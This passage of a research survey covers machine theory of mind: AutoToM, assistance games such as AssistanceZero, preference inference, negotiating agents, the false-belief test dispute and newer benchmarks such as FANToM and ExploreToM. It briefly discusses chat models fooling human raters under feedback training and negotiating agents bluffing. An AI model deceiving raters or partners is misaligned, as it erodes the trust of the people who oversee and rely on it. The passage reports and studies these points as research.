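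CLIPS models hidden facts about a person that its designers chose in advance. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates that choice. It takes a written story and a question about someone's mind, and uses GPT-4o at every stage.

1. It extracts what happened, and what each person did and said, in order.
2. It proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that might answer the question, such as a belief or a goal, starting with only the latest moment in the story.
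3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely someone with a certain belief and goal would be to act this way.
4. It applies Bayes' rule and scores the model as −*H* − α*n*. *H* is the entropy of the answer, which is highest when all the possible answers are equally likely, *n* is the number of hidden variables, and α sets the penalty for each one.
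5. If the score is too low, it adds the variable that raises the score most, or brings in an earlier moment, and tries again.

In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM's first model covers the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. It gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh, which doesn't settle the question. AutoToM then adds her goal and her action. She wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, which makes sense only if she thinks they are fresh.

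Across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM averaged 81 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 83 per cent for versions whose models the researchers specified by hand. The score that guides AutoToM's search rewards confidence rather than accuracy, so one bad estimate from the language model could end the search with a confident mistake. Zhang and colleagues report that such estimates do go wrong when several hypotheses are similar. AutoToM also still depends on normative assumptions, which now come from what GPT-4o learned from text about how people with given goals behave. Like ToMnet, it only observes other agents and does not act on what it infers.

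### Learning the goal while helping

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and reintroduced it in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The machine's reward depends on what the person wants, not on what they say about the machine, so it gains nothing by tricking them into approval. It has a reason to observe the person, ask questions, and hold back when a mistake would be serious. The person may also act in ways that make the goal easier to guess.

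Such a game is hard to solve because the machine has to plan while unsure of the goal and needs a good model of how people will respond. Most earlier experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Minecraft, a game of building with blocks, that allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

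A standard reinforcement learning method barely worked. Its assistant built none of the house at first, and only 7 per cent after several adjustments. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong and cost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero therefore separates predicting from acting. Its neural network has four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks
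- how much reward to expect from here on
- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
- the person's next action

The last two let the assistant simulate the results of each action. It searches through these simulations the way AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, does. With the same simulated person as before, the new assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

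The simulated person had to be realistic as well. Simulated people that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Those that imitated recordings of people predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best assistants were trained with simulated people that combined imitation and planning. The recordings covered only 18 sessions with five players.

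Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each built one house five times, and that house was not used to train the assistant. After a practice round, they built it in random order alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person removed one wrong block, it removed others that were wrong in the same way.

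This is one of the stronger results so far on three of the four criteria. The assistant worked with people it hadn't met, acted on its model of what they wanted, and saved them effort. The study doesn't test the fourth criterion, mixed motives, because the two players share a reward by definition. In the agenda's terms, the problem is vertical because only one person's preferences count. The comparison with the imitator is also weaker than it looks, since only nine of the recorded sessions included an expert helper to imitate.

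### Average approval and one person's preferences

Laidlaw and colleagues offer assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of teaching preferences to chat models. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chat model learns to produce answers that score highly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that raters can be fooled, and that rewarding one reply at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant. They didn't test the method in Minecraft, because raters would struggle to judge a single move.

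Another problem for the agenda's purposes is that the method pools everyone's judgements. If 60 per cent of raters prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer long ones, a reward model that isn't told who is judging will favour short answers for everybody. That is a sensible guess about a stranger, much like the prior in the example of the mug and the book, but the agenda also calls for updating the guess with evidence about a particular partner.

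A machine's guess about what a user wants can be poor. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared the overall ranking of chat models with rankings based on each user's own choices. For 57 per cent of users, the correlation was close to zero or negative. The average correlation was 0.04 with one ranking method and 0.43 with another, so part of the disagreement probably comes from the method rather than people's tastes.

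A chat model can still learn what its user wants during the conversation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can discover a user's preferences, whereas most tests of this kind have checked whether it follows preferences it has been given. GPT-4o plays a user who asks for something such as restaurant recommendations and has up to three preferences that it mentions only if asked. The assistant can ask up to ten questions, one at a time. After each reply, the assistant gives its best answer, and a judge, also GPT-4o, decides whether that answer suits every preference. Because the assistant has to use what it learns, the test covers functional as well as literal theory of mind.

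In one case the user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, and then dietary restrictions, which revealed the preference. Qwen2.5-7B kept asking about the regional food of Maharashtra and its festivals, and did not ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Across all the tasks, the four assistants (these two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral-7B) had success rates of 32 to 98 per cent, which generally fell as the number of preferences rose. All four are small models that newer ones have replaced. The simulated users were also unusually easy to learn from, since they had a short list of fixed preferences and answered truthfully.

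Later tests support the same conclusion. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) told open models part of what a person wanted done with a set of blocks and asked them to identify all the person's goals. The models could identify many of the goals but still get many of the full sets wrong. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, PersonaMem, for leaving out implicit preferences.

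Several groups have applied ideas from assistance games to language models, where nobody can list the possible goals in advance. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), Ma, Qu and colleagues have a language model write candidate goals in plain words during the conversation, then rank them by simulating users who hold each one. The list can change, which suits people who work out what they want as they talk. Ma and colleagues report that this matched users' intentions better than methods that didn't track goals explicitly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar framework to decide when a question is worth asking.

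*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) directly trains an assistant to ask clarifying questions. The designers remove some details from a description of an image and reward the assistant for recovering them from a simulated user who may run out of patience. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem during training, because the designers know exactly what the simulated user wants. With a real user, the assistant again has to assume that the answers reflect what the person wants.

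### Negotiators and bluffing

Negotiation is a harder test because each side benefits from knowing what the other wants, but not always from revealing what it wants itself. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had six GPT-4.1 agents negotiate over a new sports facility. Each agent had private scores for the options on five issues and a private minimum total score for an acceptable deal. Only three of the 720 possible deals met all six minimums.

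The method keeps a list of hypotheses about how much a party cares about each issue and which options it prefers, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every offer and statement. A language model first reduces each statement to a simple claim, such as "this party cares about the budget". The probability of that claim under a hypothesis is the share of weight the hypothesis assigns to the budget. If one hypothesis assigns it half the weight and another a tenth, the claim multiplies the odds of the first over the second by five. The table shows how often all six parties agreed in 500 negotiations per method.

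| How agents estimated preferences | Only the lead negotiator did so | All six did so |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's direct estimate | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Bayes' rule, offers only | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Bayes' rule, offers and statements | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Without explicit estimates, the rate was 0.37. Inferring preferences therefore improved the joint outcome in a mixed-motive game, which few experiments on preferences have tested. Most of the improvement came from using the parties' offers, and using what they said added a little more. When all six agents relied on GPT-4.1's direct estimates, they did worse than with no explicit estimates.

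An agent that knows its partner's preferences may still not benefit from knowing them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that language-model negotiators often identify and state the other side's priorities early, but don't reliably use them to get a better deal for themselves.

Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly truthful and leave bluffing to future work. A party that pretends to care about the budget, so that it can later trade a concession on it for something else, would shift the estimate as much as one that really does care. They suggest giving less weight to statements that don't match a party's offers. That would catch careless bluffs, but only the final deal counts in this game, so a party can make misleading early offers to match its bluff and lose little by doing so.

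## Do language models pass false-belief tests, and did the results survive criticism?

Predicting what a partner will do often requires knowing what it believes as well as what it wants, because people act on their beliefs, even mistaken ones. False-belief tests, such as the story of Sally and her marble, check whether someone can account for another's false beliefs. By 2023, GPT-4 did about as well as people on the standard stories. But small changes to the stories could make it and other language models give absurd answers, and researchers have argued ever since about what those errors mean. Later reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, avoid many of these errors but not all. The dispute seems to have arisen independently of the Cooperative AI agenda.

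### From failure to success in four months

In October 2022, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues concluded in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* that theory of mind does not emerge automatically in large language models. According to a summary in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, GPT-3 scored at most 60 per cent on false-belief questions, compared with 90 to 100 per cent for people. On questions about everyday social situations, it scored 55 per cent, compared with over 85 per cent for people.

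Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reached the opposite conclusion about newer models in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, a preprint posted on 4 February 2023. He tested the models on 40 tasks of two kinds. In an "unexpected transfer" task, someone moves an object while its owner is away, as in the Sally story. In an "unexpected contents" task, a character finds a closed container with a misleading label. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories for the study, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

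In the March 2023 version of Kosinski's preprint, the first GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 90 per cent and GPT-4 solved 95 per cent. Kosinski had compared GPT-3.5 with nine-year-old children a month earlier, but now compared it with seven-year-olds. He suggested that models had picked up the ability as a by-product of learning language, since so much writing describes people who believe different things.

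### A transparent bag

The first detailed challenge, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), came in the same month as the preprint. It changed two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each. In one of the originals, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. Asked to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99 per cent.

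In the altered story, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent.

The two stories are more informative together than either is alone, because several ways of answering would pass one of them.

| Way of answering | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what Sam has seen | Chocolate (right) | Popcorn (right) |
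| Repeat the label | Chocolate (right) | Chocolate (wrong) |
| Assume that the character is mistaken | Chocolate (right) | Chocolate (wrong) |
| Name the real contents | Popcorn (wrong) | Popcorn (right) |

GPT-3.5's answers fit the second and third rows. Its success with the opaque bag is therefore poor evidence that it was tracking what Sam could see. But its failure with the transparent bag doesn't show that it had no representation of her beliefs. To answer "popcorn", a model has to infer that Sam can see through the plastic, recognises what she sees, and trusts it over the label. A mistake in any of these inferences leads to the same wrong answer.

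GPT-3.5 was inconsistent even on the transparent bag. When the story said that Sam was delighted and the model had to name what she loves eating, it correctly ranked "popcorn" above "chocolate", by 58 per cent to 36. Ullman had first reported a failure here too, but traced it to an accidental double space between two sentences, which alone had put "chocolate" ahead.

Five of the eight alterations don't depend on a character seeing an object through a container or on top of it. GPT-3.5 still expected Sam to believe the label when she couldn't read (98 per cent), when a trusted friend had told her what was in the bag (97 per cent), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87 per cent). In the transfer story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box. GPT-3.5 predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket even after Mark had phoned to say he would move it.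 It also predicted, with 99 per cent probability, that Mark would think the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it himself.

Kosinski later objected that Ullman had picked two tasks out of 40, and that a handful of failures can't show how often a model succeeds. Ullman argued that averages are the wrong measure. If a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply, even though its score is 99 per cent. Both points are reasonable, but Ullman's argument holds only if the altered stories are as easy as they look for anyone who has a theory of mind, and nobody had yet tested that on people.

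### Shortcuts and stricter scoring

In May 2023, Shapira, Levy and colleagues turned Ullman's examples into a larger test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended hints from its owner. They applied Ullman's alterations to all of Kosinski's stories where the changes made sense, and also tested 15 models on several existing sets of questions.

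GPT-4 got 97.5 per cent of the original transfer stories right. It scored 83.3 per cent when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8 per cent when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored zero when the containers were transparent or when the object was on the containers instead of in them. An older version of GPT-3 (davinci-002) had scored 66.7 and 71.4 per cent on these last two variations. The samples were small, with 73 transfer examples in total, but as models improved on the classic story, they seem to have become more likely to predict a mistaken belief regardless of the story's details.

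Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. People seldom write down the obvious, such as that a character who sees popcorn believes it is popcorn, so a model trained on their writing may predict a surprising ending. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail as relevant, including a label that the character can't read.

Kosinski responded with a stricter test. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the revised version of the preprint, uses eight stories per task. One is the false-belief story. In three controls the character has a true belief, for example because Sam opens the bag and looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in it. The other four swap the contents and the label, or the two locations. Each story has one question about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model solves a task only if it answers all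 16 correctly. Guessing between two options would succeed once in 65,536 attempts.

| Scoring | GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 90% | 95% |
| Revised stories | 60% | |
| Revised stories with true-belief controls | 20% | 75% |

This largely vindicated the critics about GPT-3.5. Kosinski had compared the model with nine-year-olds in February 2023, but it now scored below the average for three-year-olds. GPT-4 did much better. It scored 75 per cent overall, matching six-year-olds, though it solved 90 per cent of the contents tasks and only 60 per cent of the transfer tasks. The ages are only a rough guide, because the children's figures come from an analysis of 178 earlier studies, which used other stories and usually easier scoring.

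GPT-4 passed most of Kosinski's controls but failed most of the transparent-container stories. This may be because readers of the controls are told that Sam looks inside, but readers of the transparent-bag story have to infer that Sam can see the contents.

### People and models on the same tests

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues made the missing comparison between models and people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (May 2024). They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B five tests, each in 15 separate sessions, and tested 1,907 people across the whole study. Both people and models made almost no errors on standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints, and stories involving things like misdirection.

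Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen these published tests in training. That is a fair concern about the original items, but Strachan and colleagues also wrote new ones, and the models did about as well on the new false-belief stories. Because the new stories followed the same logic as the old, the models could still have relied on a memorised plot, though not on memorised wording.

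The answer key for the faux pas test can make scores misleading. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and in every such story the right answer is no. GPT-4 did worse than people because it usually replied that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, it was right every time. Its caution may also help explain why it scored only 27 per cent on the faux pas questions that Shapira and colleagues used. LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the original test, but follow-up stories indicated that it simply tended to say that characters didn't know things.

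The most important result for this dispute comes from a control study in which Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories like Ullman's to GPT models and to 757 people. The models did badly, as before, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. Shapira and colleagues had written that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. By that standard, many adults wouldn't have it either. A single failure is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks theory of mind, although an answer in which Mark forgets where he has just put the cat still counts against the model.

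### What was GPT-4 missing?

A month later, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for the step at which the models went wrong by adding one missing inference at a time to the transparent-container story and checking whether the score rose. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They used 14 such scenarios and asked each question 20 times.

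| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| ... and recognises what the label says | | 27% |
| ... and visualises what is inside | | 56% |
| ... and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Once the story said that Anna recognised the contents, GPT-4 solved 11 of the 14 scenarios (79 per cent), close to the 90 per cent of Kosinski's contents tasks it solved by a similar measure. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the story to familiar text, because the added sentence didn't make the story any more like the classic version. GPT-4 could use the fact that Anna had recognised the ice cream, but it didn't infer this without being told.

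Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that the errors come from a poor model of the physical world and not from a failure to represent beliefs. Kosinski had similarly suggested that GPT-3.5 might not understand transparency. The results support this only in part. Stating that anyone could see into the container made no difference, so Pi and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding transparency caused the errors. The missing inference was that a person who looks at something knows what it is, which they describe as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. About half of GPT-4's improvement also appeared when Anna merely visualised the contents, so some of it may come from drawing attention to them.

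Whether this is a fault in physical or psychological knowledge matters less for the agenda. Partners seldom say that they have recognised what is in front of them, so an agent that needs to be told will predict them badly. The self-driving car in Dafoe and colleagues' example of a pedestrian with a phone has to make this kind of inference.

### A wider sample of models

Most of this evidence concerns a few OpenAI models whose training data is secret. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, which anyone can download and examine. In one passage, David leaves some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word after "David thinks the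 wine is in the". In a matching passage, David is there when Marta moves the wine. A model that always picked the original place would score 50 per cent across all 192 passages.

The average score was 56.4 per cent, and only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their probabilities according to whether the character had seen the move. The best model, from the OLMo 2 13B group, scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for 613 people who had each read one passage. Scores rose by about eight points for each tenfold increase in model size, but none of seven additional models, including some with around 70 billion parameters, scored above 73.4 per cent. Trott and colleagues didn't test reasoning models or the leading closed ones, so their results don't establish the limit of what language models can do. They show that training on text alone can produce some sensitivity to what a character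 knows, and that many models that write fluently have little of it.

Trott and colleagues also found that people and models were both more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because "thinks" often implies that someone is wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-3.5 did much worse on Ullman's transparent-bag task when asked what Sam "believes" than when asked what she loves eating.

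### Do reasoning models do better?

Ullman's stories are public, so a newer model could pass them because its training data included discussion of them, a problem Ullman anticipated in a footnote. To avoid this, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the same principles and gave them to four reasoning models. They tested one of the four, Claude, both with and without reasoning. Answers earned half marks if they were nearly right or if the model corrected itself when asked to explain.

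| Model | Misleading labels and signs (out of 8) | Phone call about the move (out of 2) | Object in plain view (out of 4) | Total (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Grok-3-mini | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude without reasoning | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 7 |

The reasoning models avoided most of the errors that Ullman had found in GPT-3.5. Claude made mistakes when it answered without reasoning. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys there himself.

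De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning helps models more reliably find answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds. They cite earlier research that concluded the same about mathematics and programming. The shoe box example fits this view, but the comparison is weak because it uses only one model and 14 scores and because, as they acknowledge, Claude with its reasoning off is not the same as Claude before reasoning training.

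No model solved the stories in which the object is in plain view. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Every model answered that Adu would look on the chest. In its reasoning, Claude labelled the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the usual answer. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the right answer requires picturing the room, which is easy for people but hard for a system that works with text.

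The wording of the new story may also explain the zeros. In Ullman's version, the character looks around the room when he comes back. The new version says only that Adu enters and doesn't know what happened while he was away, so someone could reasonably answer that he will start with the chest. De Haan and colleagues didn't test the new stories on people, and people failed half of the alterations in Strachan and colleagues' study, so these zeros are weak evidence of a gap between models and humans.

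The scores that De Haan and colleagues reprint from a 2025 study are harder to dismiss. The study used ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded collection of stories like Sally's. Some of its questions are about characters with false beliefs, and others are about characters with true beliefs.

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
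| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it became nearly perfect on stories about characters who were mistaken and much worse on stories about characters who were right, and its average didn't change. This is hard to describe as greater reliability, and Shapira and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4. The pattern isn't universal, since more reasoning effort raised o1's average from 68 to 73 per cent. But o1-preview and o3-mini would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only false-belief stories.

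### How fast was the dispute, and what is left of it?

The claim that these results were "quickly disputed" is true of the first preprint. The replies to the critics took much longer.

| Claim | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, October 2022: theory of mind doesn't emerge automatically | Kosinski, 4 February 2023 | About four months |
| Kosinski, 4 February 2023: it may have emerged | Ullman, February 2023 | Under four weeks |
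| The same claim | Shapira and colleagues, May 2023 | About three months |
| Ullman, February 2023: trivial changes expose the models | Strachan and colleagues' human controls, May 2024 | 15 months |
| The same claim | Pi and colleagues, June 2024 | 16 months |
| Kosinski's journal version, October 2024 | Pang and colleagues, July 2025 | Eight months |

The journal version, with its controls, has held up better under criticism than the preprint. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the same journal, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) reported no new failures in that version. They asked for further controls, like those used in animal studies, to rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning.

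Some of the original criticisms no longer apply to the best models. Errors such as trusting a label that the character wrote herself had mostly disappeared by GPT-5. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still describe newer models' performance on theory-of-mind tests as brittle under simple changes, but the studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024. De Haan and colleagues' results are more recent and more favourable, but they stop at GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. Current models still need to be tested on stories that people reliably get right, to see whether they still go wrong when an object is in plain view or see false beliefs where there are none.

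Two criticisms have lasted. First, a high score on the classic stories alone means little, both because the plot is so familiar and because a model can score well by assuming that characters are mistaken. Second, Ullman argues that a test can be valid for children without being valid for machines. We have independent reasons to think that a child who passes is thinking about Sally's mind, but a machine might reach the same answers by another process, so researchers need to examine the process as well as the answers.

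Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the inner workings of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and, in less detail, Gemma-2-27B-it. They found a group of components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components do this for beliefs, for outdated photographs, and in problems that don't use natural language. This suggests that the models do more than reproduce the Sally story, but also that much of what they do isn't specific to minds. The study leaves open whether they also have machinery specific to beliefs.

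The agenda's definition of understanding includes implicit predictions, so it doesn't require any such mechanism. But it does require an agent to act on its predictions, and these stories test only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do.

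## What do the harder theory-of-mind benchmarks measure?

A model can pass the Sally story by recognising its plot, so researchers built benchmarks with stories that are longer, less familiar and harder to guess. GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and 2025 did much worse than people on several of them. A 2026 study closed most of that gap on two benchmarks by using an ordinary program to track where everything was and who had seen it. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be following events through a long story, although tracking what others have seen is arguably part of theory of mind.

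### Making the answers harder to guess

Le, Boureau and Nickel published ToMi in 2019 in response to shortcuts in an earlier set of stories, where regularities in the answers had let models score well without following the plot. For example, if the right answer were always the first container mentioned, a model could ignore everything else. ToMi controls these regularities (*Jev-ToM*, 2026). It also varies the stories and mixes questions about beliefs with questions about where things are now and where they were before (*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, 2026). Its plots are still narrow, because characters can only enter a room, leave it or move an object.

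BigToM (Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) has more varied plots. A language model writes each story from a template that specifies what a character wants, what they believe, and how the world then changes. The questions are about what the character believes or will do.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, replaced stories with conversations that people join and leave. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda's new dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation and then answers several kinds of question about this one fact:

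- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- Who could correctly say what breed the dog is? The model lists the people, then answers yes or no for each.
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The model again gives a list and then yes-or-no answers.

All these answers depend on working out that Kailey missed part of the conversation. The wrong option, that Kailey believes the dog is a golden retriever, is designed to share more words with the conversation than the right one, so matching words leads to it.

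FANToM's "All" score counts a set of questions only if the model gets every one right, excluding the question it answers in its own words. A model that had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each of five questions right would complete 59 per cent of sets. GPT-4 scored about 90 out of 100 on the yes-or-no questions about who knew a stated fact, but its best "All" score was 26.6 per cent. People scored 87.5 per cent on 32 sets, though the comparison slightly favours them. They were computer science students and answered only three questions in each set, because the yes-or-no questions would have repeated the ones asking for lists.

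### Goals, deception and adversarial stories

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added questions about what people want. Its 600 questions concern simulated people looking for things at home, shown on video and described in text. The task in each is to choose the more likely of two statements. In some questions the person's goal is given and the statements are about a belief, while in others they are about the goal. GPT-4, which was given only the text, got 48 per cent right overall, slightly worse than guessing. It did worst, at 2.7 per cent, when a person opened a container and closed it again without taking anything. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 assumed the person wanted something in the container.

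*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye et al., 2024) contains 225 interactions between two people who may be helping or hindering each other. In one, Jessica tells Kevin that he will find a magazine in a cabinet, and he finds none there. She was hindering him if she knew what was in the cabinet, but may have been trying to help if she didn't. Each question therefore includes enough information about the mental states it doesn't ask about to make one of its three options clearly the most likely. A third of the questions ask what one person believes the other wants, which is closer to the agenda's concerns than anything in the Sally story.

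All these benchmarks are fixed, so models can learn from leaked questions and researchers have to guess in advance what will be difficult. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ExploreToM, a system that automates the search for difficult stories.

1. A language model proposes characters, places and objects that plausibly belong together.
2. A program builds a plot from permitted actions, such as moving an apple, salting it or telling someone about it. Someone may also watch in secret or be too distracted to notice.
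3. The program updates what each character knows after every action, so it can work out the correct answers without a language model.
4. The model under test answers questions about the unfinished plot. The search favours plots on which the model does badly, and extends them.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 per cent on one group of plots, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell to zero on another. These were the worst of 18 groups, and the search had chosen every plot to make the model fail. On random samples of belief questions, GPT-4o got 61 per cent right when the plots had been chosen to make it fail and 68 per cent right when they had been chosen to make Llama fail. Because the plots were selected this way, neither figure estimates how often GPT-4o would fail on an ordinary story.

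Sclar and colleagues also found that models did worse on questions they could answer just by following events than on questions where characters' beliefs might differ. The first kind has the same answer whichever character one asks about. GPT-4o got 37 per cent of these right, compared with 58 per cent of the second kind. The other two models showed the same pattern. The plots were selected because models did badly on them, but a model that loses track of where an object is will still struggle to say where a character thinks it is.

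### Which benchmarks are close to saturation?

The original Sally stories are now saturated as a benchmark, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 made no errors on the versions that de Haan and colleagues used.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, compared models on several of the newer benchmarks. They found incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM, so they had 510 people check a sample and kept the 249 questions on which more than 90 per cent agreed. The table combines their results with later ones for GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step.

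| Benchmark | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM, checked questions | 98% | |
| ToMi, reworded | 67% | |
| MMToM-QA, text only | 61% | 82.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | 42% | 93.5% |
| FANToM, "All" score | 41% | 87.5% |

BigToM is nearly saturated, and the original ToMi probably is too, though rewording its sentences makes it difficult again. Sclar and colleagues raised the ToMi score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 68 to 95 per cent by training it on their generated stories. The same training left its "All" score on FANToM at almost zero. They attribute this to the length of FANToM's conversations, which can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while no training story was longer than 300. A high ToMi score may therefore be a poor guide to performance on longer material.

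FANToM had the most room for improvement in 2025. De Haan and colleagues report that reasoning models' advantage over other models was greatest on this benchmark, and suggest that reasoning makes answers more consistent. The scores they draw on only partly support this. DeepSeek-R1 reached 38 per cent, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher when simply told to think step by step, and o3-mini scored only 2 per cent at its highest reasoning effort. These models are old by late 2026, so the gaps may since have narrowed. *EnactToM* (2026) notes that fixed benchmarks tend to saturate as models improve, and that leaked questions add to the problem.

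### Leaving the bookkeeping to a program

A model could score low on a long story because it misread an event, lost track of the consequences, or reasoned badly about someone's mind. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations with a system called PDDL-Mind, described in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that describes an action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. The researchers wrote rules for a few actions, such as moving, opening a container and telling someone something. The system then handles each question in four steps.

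1. A language model converts the opening description into a formal list of people, places, objects and containers.
2. The model converts the events into a sequence of the permitted actions.
3. An ordinary program carries out the actions in order and skips any whose conditions aren't met. After each one, it updates the state of the world and the list of what each person has seen or heard.
4. The model reads this record and answers the question.

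In one MMToM-QA story, Karen starts in the kitchen, walks to the fridge, opens and closes it, then opens and closes the microwave. The question is whether she is more likely to want a bag of chips or a remote control. GPT-4o listed five actions, starting with a move from the kitchen to the fridge. The program skipped that move because the fridge was recorded as an object, not a place, and carried out the other four.

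| Event | Added to the list of what Karen has seen |
|---|---|
| Karen is in the kitchen | Fridge, kitchen table, microwave |
| She opens the fridge | Two dish bowls, a bottle of wine |
| She closes the fridge | Nothing |
| She opens the microwave | A salmon, a condiment bottle, the chips |
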